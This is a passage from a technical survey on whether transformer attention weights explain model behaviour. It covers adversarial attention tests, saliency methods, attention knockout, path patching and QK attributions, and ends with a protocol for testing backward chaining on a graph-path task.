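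The simple network usually performed poorly with the adversary's weights. The comparison is clearest on IMDB, where the adversary scored 0.905, about the same as the original model, but the simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, compared with 0.863 with uniform weights. The diabetes result is less clear because the adversary used there had already fallen to 0.690 on the task itself.

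Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention learns something meaningful in ordinary training that the adversary lacks. But the diagnostic test measures whether the weights point to informative words, which is different from faithfulness. The IMDB adversary probably moved information from informative words to the positions it attended to, as a BiLSTM can. Its weights would then correctly show which vectors it averaged but mislead a reader about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that the adversaries should worry anyone who expects attention to provide a single faithful one.

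### Saliency methods for finding the important tokens

There may be no reason to use attention to find which input words mattered. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that most papers in the dispute have this aim and are intended for model developers, who need faithful explanations more than plausible ones. For that purpose they recommend input saliency methods, which estimate how much each input word contributed to a particular output.

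One simple method multiplies the gradient of the output by the word's input vector:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \cdot x_i$$

where $f_c$ is the model's score for answer $c$ and $x_i$ is the input vector of word $i$. In the running example, $f_c$ could be B's logit minus C's, which would give every token in the prompt a score for its effect on that choice. Other methods pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, or blank out one word at a time and measure the effect. Most saliency methods follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point within it. The gradient method needs only one forward and one backward pass.

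Saliency methods have weaknesses too. Blanking out a word can create an input unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the output. Some methods also give unreliable results. Even accurate scores don't show the order in which the model used the words. In the running example, they might show that A-B, B-D and D-F all mattered, but not whether the model worked backward from F or merged partial paths. Bastings and Filippova accept that the role of attention inside a model is still a legitimate subject of research.

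### What changes in a transformer

The recurrent models have one attention layer just before the classifier, so changing its weights affects only the average that the classifier receives. In a transformer, a head in layer 2 can alter the queries, keys and values in layer 3, so changing the weights in one head can change the patterns of many others. Serrano and Smith note that their results may not hold for attention with several heads or for self-attention, in which each position draws on other positions in the same text.

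How much the attention weights matter also depends on the task. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Vashishth and colleagues in which changing the weights had little effect on single-text classification but seriously hurt performance on translation and on comparing two sentences, including in self-attention networks. A path task resembles translation and sentence comparison, since the model has to relate the goal to the edges.

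Part of the second premise still fails in transformers for a mathematical reason. A head writes $\sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j)$, the weighted sum of the vectors it copies. Suppose we change each weight by a small amount $\delta_j$ such that

$$\sum_j \delta_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j f(x_j) = 0$$

Different attention weights can give a head exactly the same output. If the value vectors have 64 entries, keeping the output fixed and the weights summing to 1 imposes at most 65 equations, so a head that attends over more than 65 tokens always has such alternatives. They may be very similar to the original pattern, however. In their survey, Bibal and colleagues credit Brunner and colleagues with separating the part of attention that affects the output, called effective attention, from the part that doesn't. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly summarizes the critics'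 case as the claim that the output doesn't uniquely determine the attention weights.

The equations show that some alternatives exist, but they don't show what happens when a transformer's patterns change substantially. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tested this in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They had another language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone, then replaced the head's real pattern with the program's. The measure of fit was

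$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

where $A$ is the real pattern and $\hat A$ is the program's. With the best program for each head, this overlap averaged 69% in GPT-2 and 79% in Llama-3B.

Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by as little as 16%. When Hayes and colleagues instead gave each head a program from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of heads had been replaced. Removing the heads' output entirely did less damage than using the wrong programs. The models thus tolerated approximate patterns but not very different ones.

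This result contradicts any general claim that attention patterns make no difference in transformers. It is weaker evidence against Jain and Wallace's conclusions from adversarial search, because the researchers did not look for wrong patterns that preserve the output. The first heads whose patterns they replaced were also largely attention sinks. A wrong pattern probably makes such a head write information where it normally writes almost nothing, which would explain why replacing the pattern does more harm than removing the head.

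Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, report results that seem to support the opposite view. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, before the softmax. This raised the average weight on those tokens by 16% to 24%, but the effect on behaviour was null in GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B, mixed in OPT-1.3B, and possibly harmful in LLaMA-3.2-3B. They conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing and does not control how well it retrieves information.

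Their evidence is limited. They used only two random seeds for each LLaMA model and confirmed the rise in attention only between tokens five positions apart, although they tested behaviour over longer distances. The average rise of 24% is also oddly small. The largest constant they used, 2, multiplies the weight of a favoured token relative to any other by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the average should rise far more unless the favoured tokens already held most of the attention. A modest change spread over all heads also reveals little about a single head on which an answer depends.

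Tests of the first premise in transformers suggest that attention weights contain useful information about a token's importance, but that raw weights are a poor measure of it. *Contribution Weights* ranked the tokens in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by each of several importance scores and removed them in that order. A score that combines attention with the length and direction of the copied vector predicted the effect on perplexity better than raw attention in every model and at every removal rate.

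In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) kept the raw attention weights but learned how much to count each head from the measured effects of removing earlier tokens. Their method performed as well as methods that need many removals for each new text, whereas averaging over heads is unreliable. So attention can show which tokens influenced an output, once experiments have shown which heads to trust.

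### Two patterns that both yield B

In the running example, the two premises lead to different conclusions about the same head. Suppose B and C have equal logits, and the last layer's head at the final position determines which one the model predicts. If the prompt names the goal first, earlier layers could have stored evidence for B at the F of D-F and evidence against C at the G of E-G. Suppose the vector at F raises B's logit by 2 and the vector at G lowers C's by 2.

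| Head's attention | Path share | Effect on logits | Probability of B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on D-F | 1 | B +2 | 0.88 |
| All on E-G | 0 | C −2 | 0.88 |
| Equal on all six edges, if the other four add nothing | 0.5 | B +0.33, C −0.33 | 0.66 |

The first two patterns share no tokens, so their JSD is the maximum of 0.69, yet they produce the same choice. By Jain and Wallace's second premise, the pattern on D-F can't be the explanation for B.

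Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument implies that we should ask which pattern the model produces with its own queries and keys. If the head always attends to the edge that ends at the goal, the model chose B using D-F, and the pattern on E-G only shows what the head could have done with different weights. A second training run might produce a model that attends to E-G and chooses B by elimination, as Xu and colleagues suggest for stars with two chains. Each map could then be faithful to its own model, but neither would show how transformers in general solve the task. The third row resembles the uniform-weights test, and the lower probability shows that this head's attention matters.

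### Important tokens and steps in a computation

"The edge D-F mattered to the answer" is a claim about how part of the input influenced the output, whereas "this head looks up the goal's parent" is a claim about what one head reads and writes at one stage. The claim about the head should hold across many graphs.

The first premise tests only the first kind of claim. A deduction head in layer 2 illustrates this. It puts all its weight on D-F and none on the other five edges, exactly as backward chaining requires. Deleting A-B, B-D or D-F from the prompt would break the path, so a leave-one-out test would rate all three as important and the edges of the wrong branch as unimportant. If the three path edges tie for importance, the version of Kendall's $\tau$ that corrects for ties gives

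$$\tau = \frac{3}{\sqrt{5 \times 9}} \approx 0.45$$

This is no better than the modest correlations that Jain and Wallace found on the diabetes task, even though the head works perfectly. A head in a later layer that divided its attention weight equally among the three path edges would score 1, even if it copied almost nothing from them.

The second premise is closer to a claim about a step, because it concerns what happens when attention changes. But Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights without testing what any part of the model reads or writes, and their models had no later attention layers that could use the result. Their experiments are evidence against using a single attention map to identify the decisive words, especially when the vectors have mixed information from many words. They don't test whether a particular head retrieves a node's parent, which causal scrubbing did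 test in the tree model.

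## Tests of whether an attention pattern does the work

A statement such as "the head in layer 2 looks up the goal's parent" contains several claims, and evidence for one may not test the others. The table lists these claims from weakest to strongest for the running example, where the start is A, the goal is F and the correct next node is B.

| Claim | In the running example | Test |
|---|---|---|
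| The pattern occurs | The final position attends to D-F in layer 2 | Measure the weight on many new graphs and compare it with a baseline |
| It predicts success | The weight on D-F is higher when the model writes B | Compare right and wrong answers on equally hard graphs |
| The output needs it | Without this attention, the model can't choose B over C | Block the attention and compare with a control block |
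| It suffices to carry the information | Changing only what arrives by this route changes the answer | Insert the head's output from another prompt, or block every other route |
| It implements a named algorithm | Layer 2 fetches D, and layer 3 uses D to find B | Predict each intermediate step, then test the steps and the links between them |

Something can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. If a model has two separate routes to the same information, either route is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If it has to combine two facts, both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

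Most of the attention maps in the earlier sections support only the first two claims. Brinkmann and colleagues have some evidence for the strongest claim in the case of their tree model, because they swapped head outputs between trees to test whether each layer delivers the expected node. The extraction method in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* tests whether the model needs each attention weight, one at a time, then checks whether the important weights fit path merging.

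### Blocking attention between two positions

The usual test of need is attention knockout, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used to find where a model collects the information for a factual answer. In the running example, it would work like this:

1. Choose the position that reads, the position it reads from, and the layers and heads to change. Here they could be the final A, the F in D-F, and the head in layer 2.
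2. Compute the head's scores as usual, then set the score for that F to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens.
3. Apply the softmax. The F now has a weight of zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to 1.
4. Run the rest of the model normally and measure the change in the output, such as B's logit minus C's.

Geva and colleagues tested the language models GPT-2 and GPT-J on prompts they completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked the last token from attending to chosen words, in every head, over a window of nine of GPT-2's 48 layers or five of GPT-J's 28. In the middle and upper layers, blocking the subject ("Beats Music") reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words had its effect in earlier layers, where it reduced that probability by 35% to 45%. Information about the relation ("is owned by")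 therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

Blocking attention across a window of layers is useful because a model blocked in only one layer may be able to fetch the same information in the next. Brinkmann and colleagues blocked the register tokens in both of the last two layers for this reason. But a wide window shows less precisely when the transfer happens. Blocking also tests only the direct link between two positions, so information from D-F could still reach the final position through a third token.

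Any knockout disturbs the computation, and the disturbance alone might change the answer. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore blocks other kinds of links in the same layers as a control. Its prompts list options, each with a marker, a name and a description. For example, it compares blocking attention from a marker to its own description with blocking attention from that marker to the other options. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks attention from an identity to a cultural item associated with it and, as a closely matched control, separately blocks attention from an unrelated identity to the same item. If the heads bind the first identity to that item, only the first block should weaken the model's preference.

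### Path patching through one head

Blocking D-F can show that the final position depends on something from that edge, but not which later step uses it. Path patching, introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), can identify that step. It measures the effect of one component on another while holding the other attention heads fixed.

To test whether the layer-3 head attends to B-D because layer 2 wrote D, we need a second prompt with the same edges but with G as the goal. If the model chains backward, layer 2 should write E in that prompt, because the edge E-G ends at the goal.

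1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with all head outputs held at their saved values, except that the layer-2 head at the final position writes what it wrote with G as the goal. Recompute the feed-forward networks.
3. Save the query that the layer-3 head would form in this altered run.
4. Run the original prompt once more and replace only the layer-3 query with the saved one. Let everything after it run normally.
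5. Check where the layer-3 head attends, and how far B's logit has fallen relative to C's.

If layer 3 uses D to find its target, its attention should move from B-D to C-E. Ordinary activation patching would replace layer 2's output for every later component at once, so it couldn't separate this route from the others.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study the sentence-completion task mentioned earlier, in which GPT-2 small has to predict "Mary" because John is the one giving the book. Working back from the output, they found three heads that copy the right name, with an average attention weight of 0.59 on it. Other heads supplied these heads' queries. When the researchers replaced the outputs sent along that route with outputs from sentences with three unrelated names, the copying heads' attention shifted toward the first mention of "John". This explains why the copying heads normally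 attend more to "Mary".

They also found two heads that attend to names in the same way as the copying heads but lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. An attention map wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of head.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single routes to whole explanations. An explanation lists the routes that matter. The test gives those routes the original input and gives all other routes a different input. If the list is complete, the output should stay the same. They score it as

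$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{average change with the listed routes kept}}{\text{average change with no routes kept}}\right) \times 100\%$$

Researchers ran such a test on induction heads in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward networks. They picked the heads by their attention patterns, which fitted the textbook account, in which one head copies each token forward and a later head matches it. But the routes in that account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' contribution. Some first-layer heads attend substantially to their own position and pass on an altered copy of the token there. Adding routes through these heads, while narrowing the key route to a single earlier token, raised the figure to 48.6%.

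A head in a path model could also show a clean deduction pattern while relying on routes that the standard account leaves out. The swaps in the tree model partly guard against this because they test the head's whole output on other trees.

### Five heads that carry a rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied attention in a large language model that has to prepare for a word several tokens ahead. They gave Gemma-3-27B the first line of a rhyming couplet and tested whether it stores the rhyme at the newline, before starting the second line.

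The experiment used pairs of prompts that differ in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". At the best single layer, replacing the newline's whole residual-stream vector with the one from the other prompt made 63% of completions rhyme with the other prompt's word. This figure is the baseline for smaller interventions.

Replacing the output of any one head at the newline had no measurable effect. Ma and Rui then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by the attention weight from the newline to the rhyme word and replaced the top heads together. The top three had weights of about 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, but replacing all three had almost no effect. Replacing the top five raised the rate of switched rhymes to 46%.

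To isolate the effect of the rhyme word that passes through these heads, the researchers used path patching in two stages. They first changed only the vector at the rhyme word and recorded what each head then wrote at the newline. They then ran the original prompt without that change and inserted only the recorded outputs. Patching the five heads this way switched 57% of the rhymes, or 90% of the reference. Larger sets switched fewer, with 47% for ten heads and 32% for fifteen, and random heads had no effect at any set size.

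The results come from five prompt pairs with 20 samples each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The interval for the reference alone runs from 48% to 78%. The difference between five heads and random heads is much clearer than the difference between 46% and 57%.

The rhyme example shows that attention weights can produce a good shortlist of heads even when no single weight is a reliable guide. A researcher who tested only the head with a weight of 0.99 would have concluded that attention to the rhyme word didn't matter. The model doesn't follow a chain of edges in this example, but in a path task several heads might likewise fetch D from D-F, and changing one of them might have no effect.

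The experiment shows that the heads can carry rhyme information, but not that the model needs them. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model normally reads this information at the newline or responds to it only when someone inserts it.

### Two routes to the same answer

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found attention that is sufficient for a task but not necessary. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images and text. Each image had four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside. The model had to answer questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" by writing the letter after the colon that ended the prompt.

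Researchers identified 32 "gaze heads" that attend from the colon to the correct panel. In 74.0% of cases, replacing these heads' queries with those from another prompt made the model name the letter in the panel that the other prompt asked about. The researchers then blocked different parts of the model from attending to the image and counted how many answers were still correct.

| Blocked from the image | Correct answers kept |
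|---|---|
| The gaze heads at the colon | 88.2% |
| All heads at the colon | 98.5% |
| The tokens between the shape word and the colon | 96.4% |
| Those tokens, and the gaze heads at the colon | 2.6% |
| Everything except the shape word and the gaze heads at the colon | 95.1% |

The last row shows that the gaze heads are enough once the shape word has identified the panel. When random heads had access to the image instead, the model kept only 4.8% of its answers. But the model doesn't need the gaze heads, because it can also read the letter at the tokens before the colon and pass it on from there. Gandikota and colleagues looked for other heads at the colon that took over when they blocked the gaze heads, and found none.

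Another set of heads, which carries the panel's location from the shape word to the colon, was necessary. Blocking these heads from attending to the text left only 7.8% of answers correct, compared with 99.8% when random heads were blocked.

The table also shows that the size of an effect is a poor measure of importance, since blocking all the heads at the colon did less damage than blocking 32 of them.

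This task requires one lookup in an image instead of a path through a graph, but the problem of parallel routes also applies to path tasks. In the star-graph prompts of Xu and colleagues, the search could happen at the goal token instead of the final one. To test this, a researcher would have to block attention to the edges from each token separately and then from both together, as Gandikota and colleagues did with their two routes.

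The study also compares heads chosen by patching with gaze heads, which an earlier study ranked by where they attend while the model describes comics. Replacing the queries of the 32 heads chosen by patching switched 74.0% of answers, compared with 64.2% for the top 100 gaze heads. This favours choosing heads by their effect, although the 32 heads had an advantage because the researchers selected them on the same kind of task.

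### Why a head attends where it does

Blocking and patching test what attention does, but they don't directly explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's QK attributions, which address this question by breaking an attention score into parts.

The method first uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features. Suppose the attending position has features with directions $u_i$ and strengths $a_i$, and the other position has features with directions $w_j$ and strengths $b_j$. Apart from bias and error terms, the head's score is

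$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \, u_i^\top W_{QK} w_j$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features.

In the running example, a "the goal is F" feature at the final position might interact with an "edge ends at F" feature at D-F and add 6 to D-F's attention score. A general tendency to attend to edges might add 1 to every edge, so D-F would score 7 and E-G only 1. This breakdown would explain why D-F gets more attention more fully than an attention map, which shows only the resulting weights.

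Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The attention pattern alone shows that the model attended to "Sally", but not why. The attributions showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of a chosen set of heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

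A multiple-choice question is a closer parallel to a fork in a path. The heads that select option B respond to a "correct answer" feature at that option. Reducing this feature at B and adding it at another option changed the model's answer. But the method couldn't fully explain how the model worked out which option was correct, because parts of the vectors that the features didn't capture obscured the inputs from other tokens. Similarly, if a path model had an "on the correct route" feature, QK attributions could show that a head attends to it without explaining the search that produced it.

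The attributions also explain scores before the softmax, but an attention weight depends on all the scores. A score of 7 yields a weight above 0.99 if the only other score is 1, but 0.12 if the other score is 9. To explain why D-F received the most attention, a researcher has to examine the other positions too, including any features that lowered their scores. Kamath and colleagues can compute these negative contributions but still have to find the important ones by hand.

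Rotary position embeddings add a further complication because they change the score according to where the tokens are, and that information isn't in the residual stream. QK attributions also don't measure what the head writes. Kamath and colleagues measure that separately by calculating how much each head contributes to the link between two features. Luger and colleagues relied on this kind of feature-by-feature account to analyze the link between Ivory Coast and Zambia.

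### How interventions can mislead

Patching can put a model into a state that no real prompt would produce. In the path-patching example above, the final position still contains D from layer 2, while layer 3 receives a query based on E. A changed answer shows that the model can respond to that mixture, but it may never use the same mechanism on ordinary prompts. Setting a head's output to zero can be just as artificial. Wang and colleagues note that later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and they found that zeroing gave noisy results. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences.

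A more specific problem with knockout is that it increases the remaining attention weights. Suppose the layer-2 head gives 0.7 of its attention to D-F, 0.2 to E-G and 0.1 to other tokens. Blocking D-F raises E-G to 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, so the head now writes mostly E. If the model then switches from B to C, the cause may be the added evidence for the wrong branch as well as the loss of D. Gandikota and colleagues avoid this in some tests by keeping the attention weights and replacing only the value vectors that the head copies.

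Other heads can also compensate for those removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all three main name-copying heads from GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because heads that had done little before took over. Kamath and colleagues suspect a similar effect in Claude. They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the heads to alter the "Aunt Sally" answer, but fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed. Researchers can hold the patterns fixed to measure what a head normally contributes, or let them change to test whether the model can manage without it.

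Because of such backups, an explanation can perform well and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit reproduced 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name. They then removed the same sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model, and compared the two. For most sets the results were similar, but when they searched for bad cases, they found sets where the circuit and the model differed by as much as 87% of the model's original preference.

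The result also depends on the replacement input. Changing the goal from F to G leaves the edges unchanged. A head that only copies edges will write the same thing in both prompts, so patching it has no effect even if the model can't solve the task without it. Testing that head requires a replacement prompt with different edges.

The replacement can also inflate a score. Suppose the model gives B a probability close to 1 when the goal is F, so its loss is about 0. When all its inputs come from the prompt with goal G, it confidently writes C, and its loss on B is 10. An explanation that leaves the model guessing evenly between B and C gives a loss of about 0.69. By the formula above, that explanation would score $1 - 0.69/10$, or 93%, although it doesn't account for how the model chooses the branch. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that this can happen when a model is usually right and confident,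 and suggest comparing with the loss of a uniform guess instead. On that scale, with the guess limited to B and C, the explanation would score 0.

### A protocol for the running example

The following protocol tests backward chaining in a model like the six-layer tree model. It uses many graphs that have the same shape as the running example but vary in node names, edge order and correct branch.

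1. *Choose the heads.* Divide the graphs into separate sets. Use one set to rank heads by their attention or their effect on the answer, another to decide how many to keep, and a third for the final results. Gandikota and colleagues used 200 pairs of prompts to rank heads, 100 to choose the number and 500 for testing. For the final test, keep only graphs that the model solves with either goal, and write down the predictions before looking at the results.

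2. *Swap the goal from F to G.* Leave everything else in the prompt unchanged. The edges come before the goal, so their vectors stay the same. Backward chaining predicts this change at the final position:

| | Goal F | Goal G |
|---|---|---|
| Most attention in layer 2 | D-F | E-G |
| Most attention in layer 3 | B-D | C-E |
| Most attention in layer 4 | A-B | A-C |
| Next node | B | C |

3. *Block the predicted edges.* With F as the goal, block the final position's attention to D-F and measure B's logit minus C's. Blocking it in layer 2 alone may not be enough. This route needs only layers 2 to 4, so the model could fetch D in layer 3 instead and still finish by layer 5. The block should therefore cover layer 2 and all later layers. Then repeat the test for B-D and A-B, starting at the layers where the model should need them.

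4. *Block matched control edges.* E-G is a good control for D-F because it is at the same depth on the other branch. After the goal swap, the two edges exchange roles:

| | Block D-F | Block E-G |
|---|---|---|
| Goal F | B loses its advantage over C | Little change |
| Goal G | Little change | C loses its advantage over B |

A model that follows the wrong branch and chooses by elimination would show the reverse, so blocking E-G would do more harm when F is the goal. The control edges should also vary in prompt position, so that a head that just attends more to recent tokens doesn't pass the test.

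5. *Match the amount of attention.* With F as the goal, E-G has little weight to lose, so blocking it disturbs the head less than blocking D-F does. A further control keeps all the weights in place and replaces the value vector at the F in D-F. In one version, the replacement comes from another graph in which D is also F's parent, and the model should still write B. In the other, it comes from a graph in which E is F's parent. Layer 2 should then write E, layer 3 should attend to C-E, and the model should write C.

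If the attention changes as predicted but blocking D-F has no effect, the model may have another way to find the target. The next test is to block the goal token's attention to the edges, first alone and then together with the block at the final position.
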